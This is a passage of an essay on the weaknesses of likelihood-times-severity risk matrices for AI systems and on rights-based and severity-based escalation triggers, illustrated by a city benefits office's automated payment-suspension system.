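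### The oil leak

Krisper retells a case from Cox that uses the risk matrix in an American military standard, MIL-STD-882C. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. But the first machine's risk is rated medium because an ounce is a negligible spill, while the second's is rated high because ten pounds is marginal or even critical.

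The problem here comes from the top frequency category rather than from multiplication. The category has no upper limit, so one spill a week and 840 a week both fall into it. Severity scales can have the same fault. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the oil-industry magazine JPT of work by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, describes a matrix whose top category starts at $20 million, so a $50 billion loss gets the same rating as a $20 million one.

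The oil leak shows that a matrix can underrate small harms that happen often, which software easily produces. "Almost certain" covers both an error that happens once a month and one that happens ten thousand times a day. The leak doesn't support triggers based on severity, because the matrix overrated the larger single spill. If the payment system took a small sum from every claimant every week, a trigger for grave harm would miss that too.

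In another of Krisper's examples, the rarer, larger harm gets the lower score. A car leaks half a litre of oil a week, or 26 litres a year (Krisper gives about 100). A plane leaks 100 litres every six months, or 200 a year. On Krisper's four-point scales, the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4, though the plane leaks almost eight times as much. If the assessor had rated "twice a year" as 2 instead of 1, the plane would have scored 8 and correctly ranked above the car.

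### Likelihood when the use is new

These faults would remain even if staff knew how often each harm occurs. With a new AI system they usually don't.

*CORTEX* (2025), a scoring scheme for AI systems, bases likelihood on how often similar cases appear in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The most common kinds of failure get a 5, while rare or emerging risks may get only 1 or 2. Likelihood is then multiplied by impact, which starts at 4, so a new kind of harm begins with a score of 4 or 8. CORTEX includes later adjustments, but at this stage a lack of reports lowers the score just as good evidence of safety would.

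The incident records are also poor. According to the expert workshop held by Jackson and colleagues, reporting is selective, and the records often lack detail about what the AI did and make it hard to separate the system's contribution from the human one. Even a good record goes out of date, because most risk models describe a single moment, while AI capabilities, attackers and defences keep changing. The benefits office's supplier might replace the underlying model in June, or a recession might bring in claimants unlike those in the test data, but the form would still show the likelihood score of 2 from March.

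The people who score a risk often have an interest in the result. Under the EU's rules, providers and deployers assess the risks of their own systems (*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, 2026). Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that a limit on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. With severity at 4, any likelihood up to 3 keeps the payment system from going to the board, and even an honest project lead who is busy can find reasons to choose a 3.

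Outsiders may be unable to check how a score was reached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one AI developer's scheme, which multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score from 1 to 64. The paper gave the scheme 0% for a precisely defined method, because it was unclear how the developer arrived at the component scores.

Asking many experts only partly solves this problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Saeri and colleagues say that these figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions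 could move a risk across the 10% line. Even someone who accepted the 10% figure might call the risk "unlikely". In the benefits office's grid, it would then score 2 for likelihood × 5 for severity = 10, and a team manager could accept it.

### How far assessors agree

Cox noted that different users of a risk matrix may give the same risk opposite ratings. Recent studies of AI assessment suggest that such disagreement depends heavily on what the assessors have to judge.

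In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists practise for 90 minutes with a shared set of definitions, then rate 360 language model replies to invented mental health messages. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, was 0.161 for the likelihood of harm and 0.186 for its severity. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention disorders.

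Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different priorities and were not being careless. One looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third gave most weight to cultural context. More practice would probably not remove these differences.

The ratings of likelihood and severity also correlated at 0.914, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between the two. A matrix should combine two separate judgements, but if assessors in effect give one overall impression twice, the score is close to that impression squared.

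The study had only three raters, who judged single replies rather than whole systems. The intraclass correlation also falls when most items get similar ratings, so it may overstate the disagreement. But clinicians can disagree substantially. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated chatbot conversations. The most common disagreement, accounting for 27.5% of the 229 disagreements, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

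Assessors agree more closely on technical questions. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 in 30 instances. Their scores matched exactly in 60% of instances and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. A one-level difference can still change who makes the decision. Under NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, a model at risk level 4 needs approval from a business unit leader, while a model at level 5 needs approval from an independent committee.

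The best result comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people rated 21 narrow factors for each threat, and the researchers derived a severity band from their answers instead of asking them to choose one. In 111 of 120 assessments, the band matched the one a separate rater had reached. So a detailed questionnaire can remove much of the disagreement, at least for security flaws. Agreement doesn't show that the band is right, though, and none of these studies had people rate a whole AI system in the organisation that would use it.

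### Better measurement instead of an override

Krisper proposes replacing the risk matrix with estimates in real quantities. On this view, an override is the wrong remedy for a bad score because a trigger sends trivial and serious cases to the same board, whereas a good estimate would distinguish them and save the board's time.

Some problems with the scales are easy to fix. An office can set the bands directly, as the Australian pilot grid does, or number the categories 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 so that the labels reflect the real steps between them. In two randomised experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland and colleagues found that such labels helped readers compare risks, but that a matrix was not always better than a paragraph of text. Logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the quantity, can confuse even experts. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ecologists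 correctly read graphs with logarithmic axes, against 93% for ordinary ones.

Finer scales separate risks that a coarse scale groups together, but staff who cannot choose between "unlikely" and "possible" will not do better with a hundred levels. *AI Harmonics* (2025) defends plain ranks on the grounds that, in fields such as cyber risk, they can still give reproducible priorities when data are scarce. Reproducible priorities are useful, though they can be consistently wrong. Better scales largely answer the objection to multiplying ranks, but they do not provide a likelihood when it is unknown.

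Koessler and colleagues describe how other industries set explicit probability limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year. Koessler and colleagues consider such limits ideal in theory, but call current estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable". They therefore advise companies to use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions primarily on those thresholds.

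A risk matrix can work well when it uses probability forecasts and forecasters can score its warnings against what happened. Taggart and Wilke have built such a method for natural hazards. Storms and floods happen often enough to test the warnings, but the catastrophes that worry AI developers have not occurred, so developers cannot check their warnings this way.

Error rates are easier to estimate for an ordinary system. The benefits office could run the payment system on 1,000 randomly chosen past cases. If the system made no serious errors, the office could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%. That is far more informative than "unlikely", but up to about 120 of 40,000 claimants could still have their payments wrongly suspended, and the test would not show what happened to them after the money stopped.

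Jackson and colleagues describe a quantitative risk model for AI-assisted cyberattacks that splits an attack into steps. Analysts estimate how often attackers try, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. They use test results and expert judgement to estimate how much AI changes each number, then run many simulations to get a range for the yearly damage.

Such models can already show which step in an attack most needs a defence. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order. The models are much weaker as proof that a system is safe. They cover only the scenarios their builders chose to include, so they may underestimate the total risk. Most treat the steps as independent, though an AI that is good at one is likely to be good at others. Modelling those links is laborious because the number of pairs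 grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten. Nobody can yet check the results against real catastrophes, and the method was not designed to assess wrongful benefit suspensions.

An office that lacks good numbers can at least show its uncertainty by giving the score as a range. If staff think the likelihood could be anything from 1 to 4, the payment system scores between 4 and 16, and the office could route it by the higher figure. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), a scheme for judging AI benchmarks, goes further by starting every failure at a likelihood of 1.0, meaning certain. Assessors lower that figure only for safeguards that the benchmark's makers have put in place.

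This is probably the best case for scoring without triggers, because it makes the project team produce evidence before it can have a low score. But if the benefits office started every new system at a likelihood of 5, the score would be five times the severity. Any harm of severity 3 or more would reach 15 and go to the board until the team had evidence to lower it, so for new systems the office would have a broad escalation trigger based on severity alone. A list of specific conditions could send the board fewer cases, but the measurement argument applies equally to every low score, so it doesn't help the office choose those conditions.

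## Why severity and rights might take priority over a score

The benefits office still needs a way to choose which low-scoring systems its director should see. It could choose by the kind of harm at stake, on the ground that an organisation may not trade some harms for gains elsewhere. This argument is moral, and it would hold even if every rating on the form were accurate:

1. Some harms wrong a person in a way that benefits to other people do not cancel.
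2. A risk score lets such benefits cancel them.
3. So a score alone should not settle cases that involve these harms.

If the office could predict the payment system's results exactly, it might find that each year the system would wrongly suspend 100 claimants and save $2 million, which the city would spend on home care for 500 other people. Someone who adds up gains and losses might well approve the system. According to the moral argument, the 100 claimants would still have a complaint, and telling them about the home care would not answer it.

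A likelihood × severity score doesn't include benefits, which come in when somebody accepts the risk. The office's tolerance threshold of 15 already reflects what it hopes to gain. Below that threshold, a team manager can accept the 100 losses for the sake of the savings without asking whether the office may impose them for that reason.

### Nozick: rights as side constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of the first premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A moral theory can treat respect for rights as a goal, so that people should act in whatever way leads to the fewest violations overall. Or it can treat rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations.

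Course notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference with a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people only by executing one innocent person. If rights are goals, the sheriff compares one death with ten and carries out the execution, but if they are side constraints, the sheriff may not. According to the notes, a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on welfare, would rarely find the case so easy, because the execution could have many other bad consequences.

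Nozick's reason is that people are separate. When a sheriff sacrifices one person for ten, that person loses everything and others benefit. No larger being both suffers the loss and enjoys the gain. According to Essential Scholars (2022), the constraints protect each person's capacity to form a plan of life and act on it.

How much this proves is open to dispute. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may well show that benefits to others do not fully make up for a harm, but it does not follow that those benefits count for nothing. Nozick also declined to say whether the constraints hold when respecting them would lead to catastrophe.

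Nozick's political philosophy offers little support to a benefits claimant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains, he thought the only legitimate state was a minimal one that protects life, liberty, property and contract. Such a state would not pay benefits, and nobody would have a right to them.

### Dworkin: rights as trumps

In the introduction to *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that "individual rights are political trumps held by individuals." In his view, someone has a right when a collective goal is not a sufficient reason to deny them something or to impose a loss on them.

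In *Taking Rights Seriously*, Dworkin contrasts rights with goals such as economic efficiency. A government pursuing efficiency can justify giving one person less by showing that the total will be greater, but it can't justify overriding a right that way. Dworkin points out that this definition of a right is formal and doesn't show which rights people have. He also accepts that a right may give way to another right or to an urgent public need, though not to just any gain in general welfare.

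Dworkin also distinguishes background rights, which hold in the abstract against society as a whole, from institutional rights, which hold against a particular institution. A claimant who meets the legal conditions for a payment has an institutional right to it, even if there is no background right to welfare. So the office cannot withhold the money just because the city could do more good with it.

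That settles the case of an official who knowingly stops a valid payment, but not the case of an office that adopts an imperfect system, because every way of checking claims makes mistakes. Dworkin took up a similar problem about criminal trials in a later essay, "Principle, Policy, Procedure". He argued that an accused person has no right to the most accurate trial that money could buy, but does have a right to procedures that give proper weight to the injustice of a wrongful conviction. By the same reasoning, claimants cannot demand a system that never errs, but they can demand that whoever chooses how many errors to accept treat a wrongful suspension as an injustice and not only as a loss.

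A team manager could do that as well as a director, so this argument alone doesn't support escalation. The missing reason is probably that a director has the authority to give up the savings, while a team manager with a savings target lacks that authority and has little incentive to give them up.

### Severity in the UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer more help in deciding what an organisation should do first than philosophers' examples usually do. John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative, developed the 31 principles over six years, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They are not legally binding, and those on severity address businesses. A public benefits office has heavier duties under human rights law, but it can use the same method.

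Under Principle 14, the United Nations judges the severity of an impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its "irremediable character". *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an official United Nations guide to the principles, defines a harm as irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore people to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Money counts only as far as it can restore them to that position.

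According to the UNGP Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, an impact can be severe on just one of these grounds, so a very grave harm to one person can qualify.

Traditional risk assessment weighs both severity and probability, but for human rights the United Nations guide calls severity "the predominant factor". Probability may help decide the order of work in some circumstances. The guide also separates risks to people from risks to the business. This distinction matters because a company with a hundred projects can offset a loss on one with gains on the others, which a claimant who loses a home cannot do.

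Principle 24 applies when an organisation cannot deal with everything at once. It should begin with the impacts that are most severe, or that delay would make irremediable. The benefits office might list three possible harms:

| Possible harm | Likelihood × severity | Score | Can the office put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needless visit to the office | 5 × 2 | 10 | Yes, with an apology and the bus fare |
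| Two weeks without a payment | 3 × 3 | 9 | Mostly, with back pay |
| Eviction after missed rent | 2 × 4 | 8 | Often not, since back pay does not restore the tenancy |

Staff who followed the scores would start with the needless visits. Under Principle 24 they would start with the evictions.

The principles do not set an escalation trigger, however. The United Nations commentary on Principle 24 defines severity relative to an organisation's other impacts, so even an organisation whose impacts are all mild has a most severe one. Staff can use this ranking to decide where to begin, but not to decide which cases to send to the director. Principle 19 states only that a business should assign responsibility for addressing impacts to "the appropriate level and function".

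Shift's *Business Model Red Flags*, a guide for business leaders, is closer to a trigger. One flag is a business that depends on algorithms whose predictions or decisions can affect people's access to rights and resources. A leader can check this without estimating a probability. The flag leads to questions, such as whether the company has evidence that algorithmic profiling works notably better than older methods, and whether it could defend its decisions if challenged.

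### HUDERIA: the method applied to AI

The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has adapted these ideas to AI. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a way to assess how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's committee of ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the first part of the supporting model a year later. The method is voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies.

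In the first of HUDERIA's four elements, assessors analyse the system and its context. They may then consult the people it could affect. If the risks look significant, they carry out a full assessment and then draw up a plan to reduce the harm. They judge each possible impact by its probability and its severity, which is made up of scale, scope and reversibility. Scope here includes how long the effects last and whether the affected people are vulnerable. In one example similar to the benefits office, people on low incomes may be highly exposed to an AI model that allocates public benefits.

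At the end of the opening analysis, assessors consider whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks and, separately, whether its use is incompatible with respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The second question works as a side constraint, because a system could fail it even if its benefits outweigh its risks. But the Council of Europe gives far more guidance on weighing benefits against risks. It lists six considerations for that question, including whether existing methods would solve the problem better and whether the effects would be fair across groups, and offers no similar list for deciding when a use is incompatible with rights.

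HUDERIA also gives severity less priority than the UN guide does. Assessors consider relative probability and severity together when deciding which harms to tackle first, and may combine them in a risk matrix, a written rule or some other way. They may stop after the opening analysis if the impacts are "insignificant or unlikely". An office that rated a wrongful eviction unlikely could therefore end the process where a severity trigger would have sent the case to the director. The Council of Europe prefers avoiding harm to compensating for it afterwards, but that preference only affects cases that get as far as the plan.

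### Absolute rules and uncertain harm

The arguments from rights are clearest when everyone knows what an act will do. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, attacked them in cases of uncertainty. In their example, which Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander with a rifle can stop a skier only by shooting. The bystander accepts that it is right to shoot a deliberate killer in defence of others and always wrong to kill an innocent person, but either skier might be unaware of the danger.

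Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three ways to apply an absolute rule to such a case:

- **Forbid the act if there is any chance that it breaks the rule.** Almost every act carries some chance, so this forbids almost everything.
- **Forbid it only if it is certain to break the rule.** Almost nothing is certain, so the rule almost never applies.
- **Forbid it above some threshold of probability.** This gives workable answers for single acts and contradictory ones for combinations.

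Under a threshold of 5%, the bystander may shoot either skier if each has a 4% chance of being innocent. If the two chances are independent, the probability that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216. The probability of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is therefore 1 − 0.9216 = 0.0784, or 7.84%. This is over the limit, so the rule forbids shooting both skiers even though it permits each shot considered alone.

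The problem can arise whether or not the two chances are independent. Depending on how they are linked, the combined figure could be anywhere from 4% to 8%, and the contradiction appears whenever it exceeds 5%.

The problem grows when an office makes many decisions. If each suspension has an independent 4% chance of being wrongful, 17 suspensions give a 50% chance of at least one wrongful suspension, and 100 give about 98%. Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts, which will eventually convict someone innocent under any standard of proof short of certainty, so an absolute ban on punishing the innocent seems to forbid criminal justice altogether. An absolute ban on wrongly stopping a payment would likewise forbid the office's present manual checks, which also lead to mistakes.

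In a chapter on risk in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation, and suggests that the cutoff might be lower for graver harms. That seems sensible, but somebody still has to choose the cutoff.

### Two attempts to rescue the rule

Tarsney tries to show that the threshold need not be arbitrary. In one example, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house that afternoon. The game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than any such gain, and breaking one is worse than any such loss.

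If there is a 50% chance that painting would keep a promise, painting and the game each have a 50% chance of being worth at least 20. But painting is certain to be worth at least 5, and the game is not. So painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Tarsney argues that no rational person would choose the game. If the chance of a promise falls to 49%, painting has only a 49% chance of being worth at least 20 and the game has a 51% chance, so the argument no longer rules out the game.

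The 50% threshold follows from the structure of the choice, so nobody has to pick it, but it is very lenient. Tarsney concedes that a judge should surely not ignore a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and presents the result as a minimum that stricter principles could build on.

Tarsney would judge each choice in a combination separately. The bystander makes two choices, each of which passes, and the combined figure of 7.84% is irrelevant. This holds even if the bystander could hit both skiers with one bullet. But if one bullet through both skiers were the only shot available, the bystander would face a single choice, and it would fail. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive.

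Automation makes that odd result matter in practice. Caseworkers who decide suspensions one at a time make thousands of choices, each with a small risk of wronging someone, while an office that launches a fully automated system makes a single choice that is nearly certain to wrong someone. On Tarsney's account, with a 5% limit on that risk, the caseworkers could proceed but the office could not launch the system, even if both made the same errors.

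*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Martin Smith, 2025; not the Smith of the skiers example) addresses a different weakness. Giving a death infinite weight is the obvious way to make it outweigh any number of headaches, but it erases the difference between a high and a low chance of death. Suppose a doctor has three drugs that all cure a fatal disease, with a 20%, a 1% and a 0.000001% chance of killing the patient. The doctor should plainly use the last, but infinity multiplied by any of these chances is still infinity, so the calculation rates all three drugs as equally bad.

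Following earlier work by Chad Lee-Stronach, Smith keeps different kinds of value on separate scales and lets the doctor disregard a risk that is small enough. Smith adds that "small enough" should depend on how abnormal an event would be, rather than how improbable. On that test, the office presumably could not disregard wrongful suspensions, since people would normally expect such a system to make a few errors. This may be the most promising defence of strict priority, though someone still has to judge which events are abnormal.

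### Sunstein: precaution has victims too

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to a different assumption, that holding back is the safe course. He argues that a strong precautionary principle, which tells governments to act against any possible serious harm, gives no guidance because every option carries risks. A regulator who delays a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others without treatment. The principle seems to favour delay only because people notice the drug's risks more readily than the risks of going without it.

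The benefits office could easily make this mistake. Suppose tests show that an improved version of the payment system would wrongly suspend six claimants per thousand cases, compared with ten for the manual checks. The office reviews 20,000 cases in six months, so if the director delays the launch for that long, the manual checks will produce 200 wrong suspensions instead of 120. Probably none of the 80 additional people affected will ever know that the delay caused their suspension.

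An appeal to rights doesn't remove this drawback. Claimants wrongly suspended by a caseworker have the same right to their money as those wrongly suspended by the software, and the office is responsible for both. Because the office does the harm either way, it can't rely on the argument, often made for side constraints, that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The only good reason to prefer the manual errors would be some other difference, such as a caseworker correcting them sooner.

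### What a trigger can answer

These objections are strongest against outright prohibitions. An escalation trigger leaves the decision to a responsible person, so it does not give any harm infinite weight.

This removes the threat of paralysis. Even if half the office's projects carried some chance of a grave harm, the board could approve most of them, and it could compare the doctor's three drugs and choose the safest. This also weakens the objection based on the skiers. A rule that permits two acts and forbids the pair contradicts itself, but a rule can consistently let a manager approve each of two small systems and require the combination to go to a director.

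But the combined risk may never reach the director. If the trigger is a 5% chance of wrongful harm, two projects at 4% each go to two team managers, and nobody sees the combined 7.84% chance. A project lead could split one system into two pilots to stay below the trigger. A trigger based on a fact, such as whether the system can suspend a payment before a person has looked at the case, would send both projects to the director. The office can also apply its triggers to all the projects that affect the same claimants, taken together.

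Sunstein's objection still applies, but with less force. In the example above, a two-week review would lead to about six extra wrongful suspensions, compared with 80 for a six-month delay. The number rises if the board meets only once a quarter or if triggers send it a long queue. A board that takes Sunstein seriously would ask for the error rates of both the present method and the new one, and would treat delay as a decision that also harms people.

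The office must still choose a threshold. A trigger for "possible physical harm" catches almost everything if staff read "possible" literally. If they don't, the office has to specify how probable the harm must be. A badly placed threshold does less damage for a review trigger than for a ban, and the office can reasonably set it by how many cases the board can read carefully. But that is a practical reason, and a claimant just below the threshold could fairly say that it has nothing to do with rights.

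A trigger also cannot make the board respect anyone's rights. The director might weigh the $2 million against the 100 claimants and sign, making the same trade-off the moral argument objects to, only at a more senior level. To follow Dworkin, the office would need a second rule that savings alone do not justify approving a system likely to deny people something they are legally owed. The board would have to record some other justification, such as fewer wrongful suspensions than under the present method.

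### Risk-based and rights-based regulation

Legislators face the same disagreement. Under risk-based regulation, an organisation's duties grow with the risk its system poses, and it may have hardly any if the system is in the lowest risk class. Under rights-based regulation, people have the same rights whatever the system's risk class, and an organisation that interferes with those rights has to justify doing so.

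One argument for basing rules on risk is that regulators have limited time. A regulator that treated a spelling checker like a system for suspending benefits would have less time for the benefits system. Risk rules can also apply before harm occurs, whereas a person who relies on a right usually has to discover the violation, find a lawyer and win, often long after the rent was due. A claimant may not even know that software selected their file. Some harms are large in total but affect each person too little to make a claim worth bringing. An assessor can count such harms before launch.

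In 2021, while the EU was preparing its AI Act, the digital rights group Access Now argued that the law should be based on rights instead of risks, because rights are not negotiable and apply at every level of risk. A system rated low-risk that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits wrongs that person as much as a high-risk system would. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues in "Regulating the Risks of AI" (2023) that regulators who treat harms as risks tend to look for ways to fix a technology and seldom ask whether anyone should use it at all. A person with a right can also challenge a decision without first disproving the company's estimate of the risk.

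Rights-based law is less absolute than its slogans. European human rights law forbids torture absolutely, but it allows a government to interfere with privacy if the interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Risk-based law also contains rules that apply whatever the estimated risk, such as the EU AI Act's bans and its rule on profiling.

Risk-based and rights-based laws differ most over who must give reasons when the estimated risk is low. A purely risk-based law lets the organisation go ahead unless a critic shows that the estimate is wrong, whereas a rights-based law requires the organisation to justify what it does to each person, however rare the harm. An escalation trigger makes the organisation take on a small part of that duty internally, because the project team must explain a low-scoring system to someone who can refuse it. People affected by the system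 gain no right to be heard by the board, and would need a separate right of appeal to challenge its decision.

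## Possible physical harm

The first condition on the benefits office's list applies to any system that could injure people or make them ill. If staff read "could" literally, they would send almost every project to the board, because almost any software could contribute to an injury. For example, a spelling checker might change the name of a drug in a letter, a nurse might act on the letter, and a patient might die.

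### A foreseeable path to injury

*Medical device software*, guidance from the British standards body BSI, offers a way to narrow the trigger. It treats software as contributing to harm through a sequence of events, not as a hazard in itself. Much of software risk management is therefore finding those sequences and the points where something could interrupt them.

An office can turn this into a test. The trigger applies if staff can write down a path from the system to an injury that meets three conditions:

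- It starts with a specific failure, such as "the system suspends a valid payment", and not with "the system goes wrong".
- People who know the setting would expect each step to happen from time to time.
- Nothing in the design makes any of the steps impossible.

The payment system meets all three conditions. It can suspend the payment of someone who is still entitled to it, leaving the claimant unable to afford medicine and in hospital a week later. An experienced caseworker would not find this surprising. The spelling checker fails the second condition in an ordinary office, where nobody expects a nurse to rely on a letter for a dose, but it might meet that condition in a hospital pharmacy.

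The test still requires staff to judge likelihood, but this is easier than scoring the risk. They ask whether each step is ordinary, without estimating the probability of the whole path, which may be tiny. For example, four steps that each have a 1 in 20 chance have a combined chance of 1 in 160,000. Most staff would rate that as rare, yet the trigger applies. Like Martin Smith's account of negligible risks, the test depends on how abnormal an event would be.

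The UK Ministry of Defence points out that a fire can end in anything from no harm to several deaths, so people filling in a risk matrix struggle to decide which outcome to rate. With a trigger, they don't have to choose. If they find even one path that ends in a bad enough injury, the risk goes to senior review.

Staff may need a more methodical search for complicated systems. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, applies a technique in which analysts look for unsafe control actions and work out how each could lead to a loss. The payment system's control actions are suspending and resuming payments, so a failure to resume deserves as much attention as a wrongful suspension. The thesis uses the effectiveness of safeguards in place of probability, which helps when a system is too new to have a record.

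The wording of the trigger determines how much of this work staff have to do:

| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "could possibly injure someone" | Applies to almost every system |
| "could cause significant injury" | Leaves out paper cuts, but still applies to the spelling checker, because the imagined injury is a death |
| "could foreseeably injure someone" | Leaves out the spelling checker, but applies to a mail sorter that gives staff paper cuts |
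| "could foreseeably cause significant injury" | Leaves out both and still applies to the payment system |

The last wording is the most useful, provided the office defines "significant". Death, lasting impairment or a hospital stay would be a reasonable definition. Frequent minor injuries would then go to senior review only if their score was high enough. Psychological harm and self-harm need a separate trigger.

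### The lowest rating for a lethal hazard

Engineers have long had rules that stop a low probability from hiding a lethal hazard. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, is a later edition of the American military standard in the oil-leak example. (AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to defence procurement, dates the current version to September 2023.) The 2012 text contains this matrix:

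| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic hazard is one that could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Its rating never falls below medium, even at the "improbable" level, which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. The same hazard would be rated low in the benefits office's grid.

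This minimum rating is crude, because in the bottom row of the matrix a hazard that could kill someone is rated the same as one that could make a worker miss a single day of work. A medium rating also doesn't guarantee senior review. A separate instruction sets out who may accept each level of risk, and it requires formal agreement from a representative of the users only when the risk is serious or high. If an office copied the matrix but let team managers accept medium risks, hazards with the minimum rating would not go to senior review.

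The Department of Defense is stricter about removing a hazard from the matrix. Staff may record a hazard as "eliminated" only if it can no longer occur, which training, warnings and protective equipment cannot ensure. The third condition of the path test should work the same way. A drug pump has no path to an overdose if its mechanism cannot deliver a dangerous dose, whatever its software does. A warning label would not remove that path. Similarly, telling caseworkers to telephone claimants would not remove the payment system's path to harm.

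For software, the Department of Defense largely does not use probability, because past data cannot show how often new software will fail. Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible accident with the degree of control the software has. If a failure could kill someone and no one could intervene in time, the engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If they omit any of this work, the software's contribution counts as a high risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk. Missing evidence therefore raises the rating, although it can lower the rating in a scheme based on past incident reports.

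### Medical software and the assumption of failure

Makers of medical devices assume that their software will fail. They follow *Medical device software* (2015), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62304. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, summarises the standard's three classes: no injury is possible in class A, no serious injury is possible in class B, and death or serious injury is possible in class C. Unclassified software goes into class C by default.

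When manufacturers choose a class, they must set the probability of a software failure at 1. The 2006 edition seemed to require the same in risk assessment, which the Johner Institute thinks would have made most standalone medical software unacceptable. In the institute's example, software displays the wrong medication. The patient may notice the error, or may take the medicine and tolerate it, so even a certain failure would not make harm certain. The 2015 edition limits the assumption to classification, and manufacturers can use realistic estimates when they assess risk.

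This division of labour suits an escalation trigger because staff can assume that the system fails when they decide who should review it, and leave the board to ask how often it fails when deciding whether to approve it.

Under the 2015 edition, likelihood still has some effect on the class. Software that could contribute to harm can go into class A if safeguards outside the software make the remaining risk acceptable. Such safeguards include a motor that physically cannot turn too fast and a second, independent system on its own hardware. A component that monitors another part of the same software does not count. By analogy, a chatbot that checks its own answers would stay in the same class, but adding a separate dose calculator that can block those answers might lower the class.

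The Johner Institute also accepts having a person check the values before anyone acts on them, usually with tests to show that the check works. For escalation, the stricter military approach seems better. The check can be part of the evidence for the board, but it should not keep the case from reaching the board.

A higher class requires more documentation and testing, but not senior approval of the product. The number of classes may soon fall from three to two, as the draft second edition proposes.

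### Risk priority numbers and action priorities

Car makers also used a multiplied score, but with three ratings instead of two. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a part or process could fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection rating means the fault is hard to catch. The product of the three ratings, called the risk priority number, runs from 1 to 1,000.

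A lethal fault that is rare and easy to catch might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate nuisance might score 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. Engineers who work from the highest score down would deal with the nuisance first. If they act only on scores of 100 or more, they may never get to the lethal fault.

In June 2019 the American and German car industry bodies published a joint handbook, which AIAG (2019), the American one, announced as the first international guide to the method. It replaces the number with an action priority of high, medium or low, which engineers look up in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. A high priority requires an improvement or a written justification for doing without one. A low priority requires neither. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, prints the whole table in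 compact form, which gives these results:

| Fault | Severity, occurrence, detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal, rare, easy to catch | 10, 2, 2 | 40 | Low |
| Moderate nuisance | 4, 5, 5 | 100 | Low |
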